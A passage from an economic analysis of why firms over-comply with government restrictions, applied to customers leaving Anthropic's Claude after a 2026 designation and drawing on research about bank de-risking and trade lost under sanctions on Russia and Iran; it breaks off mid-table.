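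The theory cannot forecast how many firms will leave. Schwartz acknowledged that it had produced no useful predictions of outcomes, because nobody had measured how often courts err or how people respond. The theory does show that over-compliance can be rational for a firm that has something to lose from the government, and that it is more likely when small violations carry large penalties, but it cannot explain why the retailer would stop buying.

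### How the restriction reaches firms with no government work

A firm outside the ban may stop buying because its customers demand it. For example, a Navy contractor, to meet its flow-down duties, asks its software supplier to certify that its product contains no Claude. The supplier does not want to track which component goes to which customer, so it asks its own vendors to certify that they use no Anthropic products at all. Each demand is wider than the last because the firm making it would suffer from a mistake, while its suppliers pay most of the cost of complying.

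A small vendor at the end of this chain has no federal revenue, but it could still lose a client. If that client is worth $3 million a year in profit and will certainly leave without the certificate, a $200,000 advantage from Claude is far too small to justify keeping it (these numbers are also invented). Figma, which makes design software, was near the top of such a chain. In May 2026 it disclosed that the AI features in products it sold to federal agencies were built on Claude, and that a continuing designation might harm its government sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

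If a firm drops Claude because a customer asked it to, the request should appear in a questionnaire or contract term that the firm received beforehand. The firm should drop Claude only as widely as the customer asked, and a similar firm without that customer should keep it.

The decision rule assumes that whoever decides feels both the advantage and the loss. In a large company, the decision may belong to a compliance officer, whose job is to prevent violations. The officer gets no credit if Claude saves the retailer $200,000, but has to explain the approval if Claude later causes trouble with a customer or an agency. The officer's personal advantage, A, is therefore close to zero, so even a tiny perceived risk is enough reason to refuse. Refusing also takes less work than finding out whether the risk is real.

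A researcher could test this by comparing similar firms that differ in who has the final say. Refusals should be common where compliance staff hold a veto and rarer where the department that uses Claude decides. The internal file should also list risks without estimating what the firm would lose by not buying. A customer's ultimatum, by contrast, would lead both kinds of firm to stop buying.

**Copying peers.** A firm that does not know how risky Claude is may learn from what other firms do. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modeled people who choose one after another. Each person has a private hint that is right more often than not, and can see what earlier people chose but not their hints. If the people are companies and the hints are their lawyers' opinions, the model works like this:

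1. The first company follows its lawyer's opinion and drops Claude.
2. The second company infers what the first lawyer thought. If its own lawyer agrees, it also drops Claude. If its lawyer disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin.
3. If both have dropped Claude, the third company drops it too, even if its own lawyer thinks Claude is safe, because two departures outweigh one opinion.
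4. The third company's choice now reveals nothing about its lawyer's opinion, so the fourth company is in the same position and does the same, as does every company after it.

This is an informational cascade, and it can start in either direction from very little evidence. After ten companies, the chance that a cascade has begun is more than 99.9 percent. If each lawyer is right 70 percent of the time, the paper's formula implies that about a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong choice, however many companies follow. If the companies had pooled their lawyers' opinions, a large group would almost always have chosen correctly.

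The model assumes that everyone sees every earlier choice, which is unrealistic for software purchases. Companies rarely announce that they have renewed a subscription, but a departure may make the news, so other companies probably overestimate how many customers are leaving. They may also misread why those customers left. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) linked the two companies' plans to a wish to rely less on other firms' AI. A retailer's lawyer who saw only the headline might assume that Microsoft's lawyers had found a legal problem.

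Managers may also copy each other to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that a manager can rationally ignore good private information and do what other managers have done. In their model, able managers tend to receive similar information and poor managers receive noise, so agreeing with others makes a manager look able. A manager who fails along with everyone else also shares the blame (Moreno de Barreda 2011, *Reputational Herding*, lecture notes). Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, later showed that able managers' information doesn't have to be similar for this result to hold, except in degenerate cases, so this copying could be more widespread than the original model implied.

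If firms are copying each other, a run of them should leave the vendor after a prominent company does, without any new government action or demands from a shared customer. The firms that follow should be ones that could see the company leave. Timing alone is poor evidence, because many firms may read the same law firm's alert and leave in the same week without watching each other. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that a little new public information can break a cascade, so firms that left because they thought others knew more should return quickly after a credible official statement that commercial use was safe. Managers who left to protect their reputations would wait for other managers to return.

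A firm that fears no penalty may still stop buying because it worries that Anthropic will lose so much business that its products suffer, or that another order will suddenly make Claude unavailable. If Claude's advantage is worth $200,000 a year to the retailer and an emergency replacement would cost $1 million, the retailer should leave if it sees more than a 20 percent chance each year of needing one. After the June export order, Fortune (2026) quoted cloud analyst David Linthicum as saying, "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk". The Pentagon announced the same week that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider".

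Anthropic also told prospective investors that government attitudes might hurt its customer relationships, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). This is weak evidence that customers were leaving, because companies routinely warn investors about policy changes.

A firm that worries Anthropic may be unable to keep supplying its models can take a smaller step than leaving, such as adding a second vendor alongside Claude (multi-sourcing) or signing shorter contracts. Good news about Anthropic's finances or a court order protecting the supply of its models would reassure the firm, but a legal opinion that its own use is lawful would not. The firm would probably respond in a similar way to a long outage at a vendor that has no dispute with the government.

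A firm outside the ban might stop buying because it fears becoming a political target. Even a retailer that sells nothing to the government may need its goodwill. It could have a merger under review or fear a hostile post from the President. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, so a customer might reasonably wonder whether officials would punish it too. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Both the ruling and the warning are about Anthropic, so they make this fear plausible but don't show that customers have it.

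Political fear should depend more on officials' tone than on the wording of the law. It should be strongest in firms with pending business before the administration, some of which may hide their use of Claude instead of ending it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's friendly remarks on September 2 changed the tone but left the designation in place, so they could have served as a test of which fear was driving firms. Only firms afraid of politics, not of the designation itself, should have relaxed, but Michael's post the next day largely ruined the test.

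A single firm may have several of these motives. A compliance officer who refuses Claude can cite both a customer's questionnaire and a competitor's departure, and may not know which mattered more. Cost can also give a firm a good reason to leave, whatever the Pentagon does, which makes its motives harder to separate. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) cites an AI consultant who said one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month.

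### What stops the spread

A large product advantage is the vendor's most direct protection against losing customers. If Claude were worth $10 million a year to the contractor instead of $2 million, the contractor's break-even risk would rise from 1 percent to 5 percent and it would keep buying. But whoever makes the decision has to see the advantage, which shrinks as competitors improve or cut prices. Matt Rogers, a chief executive quoted by Axios, said that some open-source models were already as good without the price tag. For a customer who agrees with Rogers, the advantage A is near zero or negative, and a small legal worry is enough to end the contract.

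A firm is also more likely to keep buying if it can cheaply separate covered from uncovered work. Suppose the contractor spends $500,000 a year on separate accounts and access controls, so that nobody can use Claude on a military project, and its perceived risk falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. The expected loss drops from $4 million to $400,000. Adding the cost of separation brings the total to $900,000, which is less than the $2 million advantage, so the contractor keeps Claude. A software company that sells one product to everybody cannot separate its customers so easily and may have to build two versions. Separation reduces only the risk of an accidental violation, so it doesn't help a contractor that fears punishment for lawful commercial use.

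Customers who visibly keep buying can start a cascade in the vendor's favor, and they give compliance officers at similar firms an example to cite if things go wrong. In April 2026, a month after the designation, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the corporate-card company Ramp that Axios cited. That could reassure a retailer somewhat. It would be less useful to a shipyard's insurer, because a count of business customers does not show whether firms with military clients stayed. The insurer's lawyers would want to know what other insurers had done.

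## What did banks do when serving risky customers became costlier?

During the 2010s, many large international banks dropped customers that earned them little and could expose them to a huge fine. Lawful companies lost exports as a result. Researchers have measured both the withdrawal and the lost exports, but they disagree about how much of the withdrawal the rules caused. A firm deciding whether to keep a restricted vendor faces the same trade-off as the banks, but it weighs the risk against the vendor's advantage instead of the profit on a customer.

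### How a payment crosses a border

A correspondent bank makes payments on behalf of another bank, called the respondent, which is usually in another country. The US Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* (2022) puts the value of all cross-border payments at almost $150 trillion in 2017.

Suppose a Croatian furniture maker sells tables to a shop in Chicago. The shop's bank and the furniture maker's bank hold no accounts with each other, but the Croatian bank keeps a dollar account at a large New York bank, its correspondent. The money then moves in three steps:

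1. The shop's bank sends the dollars to the New York bank.
2. The New York bank adds them to the Croatian bank's account and notifies it.
3. The Croatian bank credits the furniture maker.

A correspondent may also provide a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the exporter once documents prove that the goods have shipped. Letters of credit matter most when the buyer and seller have little reason to trust each other and could not easily enforce a contract.

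The New York bank knows the Croatian bank but has never dealt with the furniture maker or the Croatian bank's other business customers. If one of them is laundering money, the payments run through the New York bank. The Congressional Research Service notes that correspondents may be liable for their respondents' violations and also risk their reputations. The New York bank can ask the Croatian bank about its customers, which costs money, or it can close the account, which cuts off all of those customers at once, including the furniture maker.

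### The BNP Paribas penalty

In June 2014 US authorities fined BNP Paribas, a French correspondent bank, $8.9 billion for violating sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The fine was unexpectedly large. BNP Paribas had set aside $1.1 billion for litigation, and the highest earlier fine was the $1.9 billion that the British bank HSBC paid in December 2012 (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, *Broken Relationships*, 2023). The US Department of Justice made clear in 2014 that US courts could hear cases over any transaction, anywhere in the world, that threatened the integrity of the US financial system. Other banks expected stricter enforcement, including of the separate rules against money laundering and terrorist financing.

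The fine raised the loss that correspondents of small banks in Croatia or Moldova had to consider, even though it did not change what those small banks were doing. In a hypothetical example, a correspondent earns $100,000 a year from a respondent with 2,000 business customers. If the worst fine it can imagine is $1.9 billion, the account is worth keeping only if the yearly chance of it leading to such a fine is below 1 in 19,000. If the worst fine is $8.9 billion, the chance has to be below 1 in 89,000. No compliance department can estimate a risk that precisely, so a cautious one closes the account because one of the respondent's customers might be a criminal, and all 2,000 lose their access to dollars.

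The cost of checking can have the same result even without a fine. If new checks on the respondent cost $120,000 a year, the account loses money even when the bank is certain that the respondent's customers are honest. The costs of fines and checks both rose after 2014, and banks came to see correspondent banking as a high-risk business with low margins.

A few banks handle most trade finance, so a handful of their decisions can affect a whole country. Borchert and colleagues cite research showing that the five largest US banks hold 92 percent of US trade finance claims.

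### Fewer relationships, more payments

*Heat versus Light* (Nance, Tsingou and Kay, 2021), a fact-check for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reported figures for 2011 to 2019 from the Bank for International Settlements, which counts correspondents using records from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment messages. The number of active correspondents fell by 22 percent, and the number of corridors, meaning routes from one country to another that carry any payments, fell by about 12 percent. Over the same period, the number of payment messages rose by roughly 45 percent and the value of the payments by about 22 percent.

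Individual countries had very different experiences, as these figures from the same fact-check show.

| Place | Correspondent relationships | Number of payments | Value of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | −22% | +45% | +22% |
| Singapore | −12% | +51% | +25% |
| Vanuatu | −58% | +45% | +65% |
| Bahamas | −35% | +40% | −33% |
| Cyprus | −34% | −40% | −82% |

Globally, 22 percent fewer correspondents handled 45 percent more messages than in 2011, so the average correspondent handled about 86 percent more. Borchert and colleagues also found growing concentration. Their Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) for the number of correspondents in each corridor was stable until 2014 and then rose steadily until 2022.

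Payment chains also grew longer. The United States and Germany were home to 73 percent of correspondent banks in 2013 and 60 percent in 2019. Banks elsewhere filled only part of the gap. A Moldovan bank that loses its New York correspondent might, for example, send its dollar payments through an Austrian bank that still has one. The payments still arrive, but one more bank checks them and charges a fee. For banks in Eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union and North Africa that kept access to correspondent services, the cost of those services rose by an average of 35 percent between 2017 and 2019.

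Longer chains also make the growth in payments harder to interpret. A payment that crosses two borders instead of one can produce two cross-border messages, so part of the increase may reflect longer payment routes rather than more trade.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, collected separate counts from 345 banks in 48 jurisdictions. Borchert and colleagues used these counts to divide 17 emerging European countries into two groups. The harder-hit countries lost an average of 19 percent of their correspondents between January 2011 and June 2016, compared with 7 percent for the others.

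Global totals can rise even as some customers are seriously harmed. The value of payments fell in 78 of 228 jurisdictions. Even where it rose, a few large companies could account for the increase while hundreds of small exporters lost access. Finding out whether this happened requires data on individual firms.

### What happened to exporters

Lea Borchert, Ralph De Haas, Karolin Kirschenmann and Alison Schultz studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. They surveyed 23 local banks about the correspondent banks they had in different years. They located the local banks' branches and linked each exporter to all the branches in its village, town or city.

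A locality counts as treated from the year in which at least one of its branches loses a correspondent relationship. Firms in localities that have not yet lost one serve as the comparison group. The researchers matched each treated firm with the comparison firm most similar in exports, assets and productivity, choosing among firms in the same country and industry that had also exported in the year before the loss. This reduced the sample from 224,346 exporters to 23,751, in 706 localities.

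Their method is a difference-in-differences comparison. For each number of years k after the loss,

effect after k years = (change among treated firms) − (change among comparison firms)

with both changes measured from the year before the loss. If the share of firms that export fell from 100 to 80 percent in treated localities and from 100 to 90 percent elsewhere, the effect would be a fall of 10 percentage points.

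Localities lost correspondents in different years. The standard regression for such data can give misleading results if the effect grows over time or differs between firms, because of how it weights the effects from different years. The researchers therefore used an estimator developed by Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille, which compares newly affected firms only with firms that are still unaffected and then averages the results.

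In the 2023 version of the study, firms in treated localities were immediately 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than comparison firms. After two years their export revenue was 53 percent lower, counting firms that had stopped exporting. They gradually sold more at home, but not enough to make up the loss. They employed 3.3 percent fewer people within a year and 11.8 percent fewer after four years.

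The researchers later linked each firm to its main bank instead of to every branch in town. Borchert and De Haas summarized the new results in a column that IPP Media reprinted as *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024).

| Effect of a lost correspondent | 2023: firms in affected localities | 2024: firms whose main bank was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exporting, at first | −3.8 points | −5.2 points |
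| Chance of exporting, after four years | −35.2 points | −19.8 points |
| Export revenue | −53% after two years | −57% after four years |

The newer figures are the better guide because they compare firms that used an affected bank with firms that did not. They also cast doubt on the 35-point estimate. A town's average includes firms whose own bank lost nothing, so the effect on a town should usually be smaller than on the bank's own customers. The discrepancy may arise because the data on main banks mostly cover larger firms, which cope better. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its long-run size is uncertain.

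The study can measure the effect of losing a correspondent only if affected and comparison firms would otherwise have developed in the same way. With the main estimator, the two groups' exports followed similar paths before the loss. The size of the local economy, the productivity of local firms and the health of local banks did not predict which localities would be affected. A second estimator gave similar results but found small differences between the groups before the loss.

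The harm to a firm also depends on how many of its competitors lose access. When few do, foreign buyers can turn to an unaffected supplier in the same country. The 2023 version estimates that an affected firm's chance of exporting falls by 11.2 percentage points if it is the only one affected in its industry, and by less as more of its competitors are affected. Unaffected firms also become slightly less likely to export, perhaps because some buyers stop buying from the country.

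Small and young firms suffered most, as did customers of banks that started with few correspondent banks. *Broken Relationships*, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues (version forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*), reports that some firms shut down.

The researchers also looked for an effect on national trade by comparing each industry's trade growth in the 12 months before and after the BNP Paribas fine of June 2014, in the 17 emerging European countries. Export growth fell by 8 percentage points more in countries with high withdrawal than in the others, and import growth fell by 24 points more. The 2024 column gives the same two figures. For example, if export growth fell from 15 to 10 percent in a low-withdrawal country, the estimate implies a fall from 15 to 2 percent in a high-withdrawal one.

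This national result is weaker evidence than the comparison of firms. The dollar rose sharply in late 2014, and conflict disrupted trade with Russia and Ukraine. The researchers adjusted for the dollar and got similar results without those two countries. But their measure of withdrawal runs from 2011 to 2016, so it includes banks that left before the fine and banks that may have left because trade was already shrinking. They acknowledge that the measure does not show how much of the withdrawal the fine triggered.

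### The case against blaming the rules

Nance and colleagues agree that banks cut ties with whole regions and types of customer. But they doubt that anti-money-laundering rules were the main cause or that the economic damage was widespread.

They first object that correspondent relationships were already declining in 2011, before the large fines. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) traces the decline to the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which banks concentrated on their main markets and regulators made them hold more capital and cash. Those requirements made correspondent banking less attractive even when every customer was honest. The popular explanation came later. Of the 2,170 news items Nance and colleagues found that mentioned both de-risking and laundering, 96 percent appeared after the start of 2014.

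They also argue that banks exaggerated the danger. Large US fines punished repeated, serious violations, so a bank did not risk losing a billion dollars by missing one suspicious payment. HSBC paid a $1.9 billion penalty after it understaffed its compliance department and failed to review transactions its own systems had flagged. The penalty was 0.07 percent of its holdings, and its profits rose the next year. The IMF calculated that money laundering and terrorist financing accounted for only 16 percent of what banks paid for misconduct.

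Banks and banking authorities gave conflicting reasons for the decline in correspondent banking. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 95 percent of large international banks attributed it to concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing, compared with 48 percent of banking authorities and 19 percent of local and regional banks. The authorities most often cited low profitability (64 percent).

Globally, the price of sending $200 home fell from about 9.5 percent of the amount in 2009 to 7.2 percent at the end of 2017, although critics of the rules had warned that migrants would pay more. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the region that had lost the most correspondent banks, the price rose slightly between 2018 and 2019, from 5.9 to 6.2 percent.

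Charities are a harder case for the sceptics. In a 2016 survey, two-thirds of US nonprofits working internationally reported trouble with banks, although only 15 percent had it regularly. Nance and colleagues point out that respondents named Europe more often than the Middle East as a destination for delayed transfers, which is odd if banks were mainly afraid of financing terrorism. But if charities send far more transfers to Europe, respondents would name it more often even if each transfer there were less likely to be delayed.

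### Which findings survive

The sceptics are right that one cause cannot explain the whole decline, because a fine in 2014 cannot have started a retreat that was under way in 2011. The fine could still have accelerated the retreat or changed which customers banks dropped, and the rise in concentration after 2014 is consistent with that. Borchert and colleagues say the number of correspondents was stable until 2013, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier decline that Nance and colleagues describe. Comparing yearly counts for each country with the dates of major fines would help settle this.

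The comparison with HSBC's total holdings is less convincing. A bank deciding whether to keep one respondent compares the possible fine with the profit from that respondent, which may be tiny. HSBC's penalty was also about 12 percent of its 2012 profit, and BNP Paribas was fined more than four times as much as HSBC. Thomas Curry, who headed the OCC, a US bank regulator, told Nance and colleagues that possible criminal prosecution was "a major motivation for banks". If only egregious offenders faced such penalties, careful banks that dropped lawful customers out of fear were over-complying.

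BNP Paribas paid penalties for breaking sanctions, not for laundering money. The distinction matters for deciding which law to reform, but it has less bearing on how correspondent banks respond. A correspondent that fears either kind of penalty has to find out who its respondent's customers are, and it can avoid both by closing the respondent's account.

Low profit and costly rules are often parts of the same explanation. In 2019 Borchert and colleagues surveyed 91 respondent banks in 28 economies. Asked for the main reason for the decline, 37 percent said their business was too small to justify the cost of extra checks, 32 percent named stricter enforcement, and only 3 percent named weaker demand from their own customers. A bank that gave the first answer could truthfully tick either "profitability" or "regulation" on a simpler questionnaire, which may explain part of the disagreement in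 the World Bank survey.

Another weakness of all these surveys is that large banks had a reason to blame the rules, since complaints about de-risking helped persuade US and European authorities to review them. The respondents were also describing other banks' decisions, and few would volunteer that their own controls were poor.

The criticism weakens the finding of harm to exporters least, because that harm does not depend on why the correspondent banks left. A furniture maker that can no longer receive dollars loses the sale whether the New York bank was worried about prosecutors or about its profit margin. The finding would be in doubt if correspondents left because they expected the customers of the bank they dropped to export less, but the similar trends before the loss make this less likely.

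How much of the decline was over-compliance is unknown. None of these studies separates the respondents that banks cut off because of fear from those they cut off because of inadequate controls or new capital requirements.

### Which customers went first, and whether they came back

Banks tended to keep large customers. In Global Trade Review's *The new iron curtain*, the head of trade finance at TBC Bank, Georgia's largest bank, said its size had helped it keep strong relationships with US and European correspondent banks. A banker at another lender in the region, which was short of dollars, said customers it could not serve were moving to other banks. Borchert and colleagues found that small exporters often could not switch banks.

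Banks responded to suspicion as well as size. A survey by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), reported by Trade Finance Global, found that the number of correspondent banks fell by an average of 24 percent between 2012 and 2018 across the countries where the EBRD works. Croatia and Turkey lost less than 15 percent, while Latvia lost 29 percent, Tajikistan 48 percent and Moldova 55 percent. Some of the countries with large losses had serious money-laundering problems. A lawful exporter in Moldova could therefore lose access to correspondent banking partly because of what other Moldovan companies had done.

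Banks withdrew gradually overall, but the change was sudden for the customers who lost their accounts. A 22 percent decline over nine years is less than 3 percent a year, and even Moldova's loss was about 12 percent a year. Still, Steven Beck, head of trade finance at the Asian Development Bank, described de-risking as accelerating at "a head-spinning pace" in TXF's *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking*. Official guidance suggests that short notice was also a concern. The OCC (2016) listed good practices that included giving foreign banks enough time to find a replacement before closing their accounts and considering the effect on whole groups of customers.

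The chance that an affected firm would still export kept falling for years after its bank lost the correspondent. Only a small part of the effect was visible after six months.

There is little evidence that banks resumed these relationships. Global Trade Review's *EBRD takes on de-risking as Russian sanctions bite* described a years-long decline that banks in Eastern Europe and Central Asia feared was speeding up. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2025), found that Finnish banks were rejecting a growing share of companies' account applications, about 11 percent in 2024. Borchert and colleagues expect recovery to be slow because banks and exporters have to rebuild local knowledge and trading relationships. This evidence is indirect, since none of it tracks how many individual relationships resumed.

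Profit per customer helps explain most of these findings. Checking a small respondent can cost nearly as much as checking a large one, so the same rule may make one account unprofitable and barely affect another. In the earlier example, the account that earned $100,000 could not cover $120,000 of checks. An account that earned $2 million could, and the correspondent would keep it unless it put the yearly chance of an $8.9 billion fine above about 1 in 4,700.

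## How do firms react to sanctions that do not forbid their trade?

Many firms give up lawful trade when a government imposes sanctions. After Western countries and Russia sanctioned each other in 2014, goods that neither side had banned made up about 90 percent of the West's lost exports to Russia. Some of that loss came from the conflict and from trouble with payments, so over-compliance does not explain all of it. Limited evidence suggests that firms returned slowly or not at all after governments lifted or clarified sanctions.

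Sanctions provide a clearer test than the rules behind bank de-risking, because a sanctions order specifies the goods or people it covers. Researchers can therefore measure what happened to the trade it did not forbid.

### How a sanction reaches firms it does not bind

A direct prohibition binds firms within the government's jurisdiction. US sanctions, for example, typically bar Americans from some or all dealings with listed foreign people and companies. A secondary sanction threatens foreign firms that the prohibition does not bind. If they deal with the target, the US may put them on a sanctions list too, or cut them off from American business. In a voluntary withdrawal, a firm stops trading with the target although no government has forbidden the trade or threatened to punish the firm for it.

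A Chicago bank that handles dollar payments for a Russian bank on a US sanctions list is breaking US law. A Turkish bank with the same customer may not be breaking any law that applies to it, but it could lose its dollar accounts through a secondary sanction. An Indian clothing chain that closes its Moscow shops because its customers are angry about the war is withdrawing voluntarily.

Verdier (2023), in *Sanctions Overcompliance*, a legal analysis of US sanctions, identifies three respects in which a firm can over-comply:

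- **What it stops doing.** A US bank ends all business with a Russian bank when the sanctions forbid only certain payment accounts.
- **Whom it avoids.** A US bank drops a Russian company because one of its executives is on the list, although the company is not.
- **Whose rules it follows.** A European bank cuts off Russian companies that only the United States has sanctioned, in business that has no link to the United States.

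Verdier counts obedience to secondary sanctions as over-compliance of the last kind, since the foreign firm is not formally bound. But the Turkish bank may have no doubt about what will happen if it keeps its customer, in which case clearer wording would not reassure it and might even make it drop the customer sooner. Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic worked partly in this way, because a contractor that read it literally had good reason to fear losing its Pentagon work.

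The European Union's Blocking Statute is meant to protect European companies from secondary sanctions by forbidding them to comply with certain US sanctions. According to Verdier, a company that fears US penalties may leave Cuba or Iran entirely and cite money-laundering risk or concern for its reputation, because admitting the real reason could break European law. Companies' public explanations are thus weak evidence of why they left, which makes trade records more useful.

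### How much lawful trade with Russia disappeared?

Western countries began imposing sanctions on Russia in March 2014, after its intervention in Crimea. They started with travel bans and asset freezes, and in the summer added limits on finance for large Russian banks and on a few kinds of exports. In August Russia retaliated by banning many Western foods.

In *Friendly fire*, Crozet and Hinz (2017) used monthly trade data for 2012 to 2015 from the 37 sanctioning countries, Russia and 40 other large exporters. They left out goods that the West had restricted, such as arms and oil equipment. They also left out aircraft and nuclear reactors, which sell too irregularly to show a trend. They sorted the remaining Western exports into food on Russia's banned list and everything else.

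Their model, in simplified form, is

exports = exporter's capacity × importer's demand × ease of trade between the two × e^(βS)

where S is 1 if the two countries are in the sanctions dispute and 0 if they are not. The data determine β, which measures the effect of the dispute. If β were −0.15, for example, exports would be 14 percent lower than without it. Crozet and Hinz set S to zero to predict what each country would have exported, let production and spending adjust, and subtracted actual exports from the prediction.

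| Western exports to Russia, to the end of 2015 | Loss | Loss as a share of predicted exports |
|---|---|---|
| Food under Russia's embargo | $4.1 billion | 38% |
| Goods under no embargo | $39.7 billion | 14% |
| Total | $43.8 billion | 15% |

Goods under no embargo thus made up 91 percent of the loss. In the journal version, Crozet and Hinz (2020) put the total loss slightly lower, at $42 billion, or 0.3 percent of the sanctioning countries' worldwide exports, but still found that most of it was in goods Russia had not targeted.

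The 91 percent figure is easy to misread because embargoed food was less than 4 percent of predicted exports. Even a modest percentage fall in other exports was bound to be larger in dollars, though exports of embargoed food fell much more steeply. For a firm whose product was not banned, the 14 percent average loss is more informative.

Crozet and Hinz also examined 5,746 French firms that had sold to Russia. They compared each firm's sales of a product to Russia with its sales of the same product to nearby European countries, such as Poland and Finland. The table shows the results for products that were not embargoed.

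| Period | Events | Fall in chance of exporting to Russia | Fall in value exported |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 to February 2014 | Unrest in Ukraine, no sanctions | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| March to July 2014 | Travel bans and asset freezes | 9.5% | 18.7% |
| August to December 2014 | Financial and trade sanctions, Russian food embargo | 15.4% | 21.7% |

Nearly two-thirds of the eventual fall in value had therefore happened before any Western government imposed a sanction. Firms could not have been over-complying with sanctions during that period, although some may have anticipated them. Crozet and Hinz's term "friendly fire", meaning losses that sanctioning countries inflict on themselves, fits the later part of the decline better.

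Crozet and Hinz tested whether a consumer boycott or a payments problem explained the losses, and found stronger evidence for a payments problem. If Russian shoppers had been boycotting Western brands, consumer goods and famous French luxury labels should have suffered most, but they did not. To test the payments explanation, Crozet and Hinz ranked products by how often Turkish exporters used letters of credit to secure payment for them. From March 2014, the value of exports fell further for products that relied more on letters of credit, and this was clearest among large exporters. Before the sanctions, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

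Letters of credit covered only about 5 percent of trade in the average product, so they probably explain only part of the loss. The result also means that some exporters that lost sales were not over-complying. A French machine maker, for example, might have wanted to sell to Moscow but found no bank willing to secure the payment. A bank that refused may have been over-complying, or it may have judged correctly that its Russian partner was now a bad risk.

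Exporters did not make up for their lost sales to Russia by selling more in other countries. Firms that had sold unbanned products to Russia cut their total exports of those products by 5.7 percent compared with other firms. Lost sales to Russia accounted for about 3.5 percentage points of that fall.

### Which exporters left and which stayed

Crozet, Hinz and colleagues (2020), in *Worth the pain?*, asked which French firms kept selling to a sanctioned country. They used monthly customs records of more than 150,000 exporters, covering two years before and two years after each change in sanctions. Their model gives the chance that a firm exports to a country in a given month:

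chance = Φ(firm's condition that month + country's demand + firm's lasting tie to the country + γ × sold there in the past year + β × sanctions)

The function Φ turns the total score into a probability between 0 and 1. The model controls for how each firm was doing elsewhere that month, so it does not count a firm's general decline as a reaction to sanctions.

After the European Union tightened its sanctions on Iran in January 2012, the average firm in the comparison had an 11.4 percent chance of exporting to Iran in a given month. The model predicts 18.9 percent without sanctions, so the sanctions cut the number of exporters by about 39 percent. For Russia after August 2014, the chance was 18.6 percent instead of the predicted 24.3 percent, so the number of exporters fell by about 23 percent.

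These numbers do not measure over-compliance, because the study tracks firms and destinations without separating banned from lawful products. A cheese maker that Russia had shut out counts as a firm that stopped exporting. The differences between firms are more revealing:

- **Size.** Large exporters were much more likely than small ones to give up on Iran, by 5.7 percentage points. In Russia size made no difference.
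- **Experience.** Firms already selling to Iran were better able to continue, once the model allowed for their higher starting point. About a fifth of the total effect came from the higher cost of entering the market.
- **Payments.** Firms whose products relied on letters of credit were more likely to leave both countries, but only by 0.6 points in Iran and 0.3 in Russia.
- **Hard markets.** Firms that also sold to countries under French travel warnings held on slightly better in Russia, by 0.8 points. In Iran they did no better than others.
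- **Neighbors.** Firms that also sold to nearby countries stopped direct exports more often. Crozet and colleagues suspect that some of them were sending goods through those neighbors.

The result for large exporters contrasts with de-risking, in which banks tended to keep their large customers because those customers were worth the cost of checking. Here the large firm itself decides whether to trade. Crozet and colleagues suggest that large firms are more visible, have a reputation to protect and face more political pressure. A large French company may also have more American business to lose, which would raise L, the loss from a penalty, by more than trade with Iran could make up for. That would help explain why size mattered in Iran, where US measures were severe and long-standing, but the data do not test this directly.

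The neighbor result is a reason for caution about all such studies. In customs records, a firm that reroutes its goods looks like one that has withdrawn, so the records can overstate how much business firms gave up.

### Banks cut lending at home and increased it abroad

Parts of the same banking group can respond differently to sanctions. In *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses*, first issued in 2018, Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch used a difference-in-differences comparison to study eleven sanctions episodes between 2002 and 2015. Banks located in Germany reduced their positions in countries with sanctioned entities by 38 percent. The average German branch or subsidiary abroad did not change its positions, and those in countries with low financial standards increased their lending relative to others.

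The published version, by Efing, Goldbach and colleagues (2023), reports a stronger contrast, in which affiliates outside Germany increased their lending. Some were in countries that had imposed no sanctions, so the loans may have been lawful there. But affiliates in countries that had imposed sanctions, as Germany had, also lent more if those countries had weak institutions and weak policies against crime.

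The German banks' affiliates increased their lending where the law was looser or the authorities were less likely to enforce it, and some may have broken the rules. The banks therefore seem to have paid close attention to their actual legal risk. They probably didn't leave mainly to protect their reputations, since their affiliates belong to the same groups and should then have left too. Because the affiliates lent more, the 38 percent fall probably overstates how much credit the banking groups withdrew. The figure also covers whole countries, so it includes loans that the sanctions banned.

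A bank's caution can also affect trade between two countries that have imposed no sanctions. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, summarized a 2024 study in which Haishi Li and colleagues examined companies trading with Russia from India, Mexico, Pakistan and Vietnam. Multinationals from sanctioning countries were less likely than local firms to get finance for this trade from banks in their home countries. Finance became more expensive for these multinationals, and they traded less in goods that depend heavily on it.

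### Why firms go further than the law

Verdier gives six reasons why firms turn down profitable deals that the law allows, even though a firm that knew exactly where the law's limits were could make them all. The last column of the table below is an inference from his examples about whether clearer rules would help.

| Reason | Example | Would clearer rules bring the firm back? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear law | The American head of a Russian joint venture cannot tell whether stepping aside from deals with listed customers is enough | Probably |
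| Unpredictable enforcement | Prosecutors treat a bank's attempt to stay just inside the rules as evasion | Only if enforcers commit themselves too |
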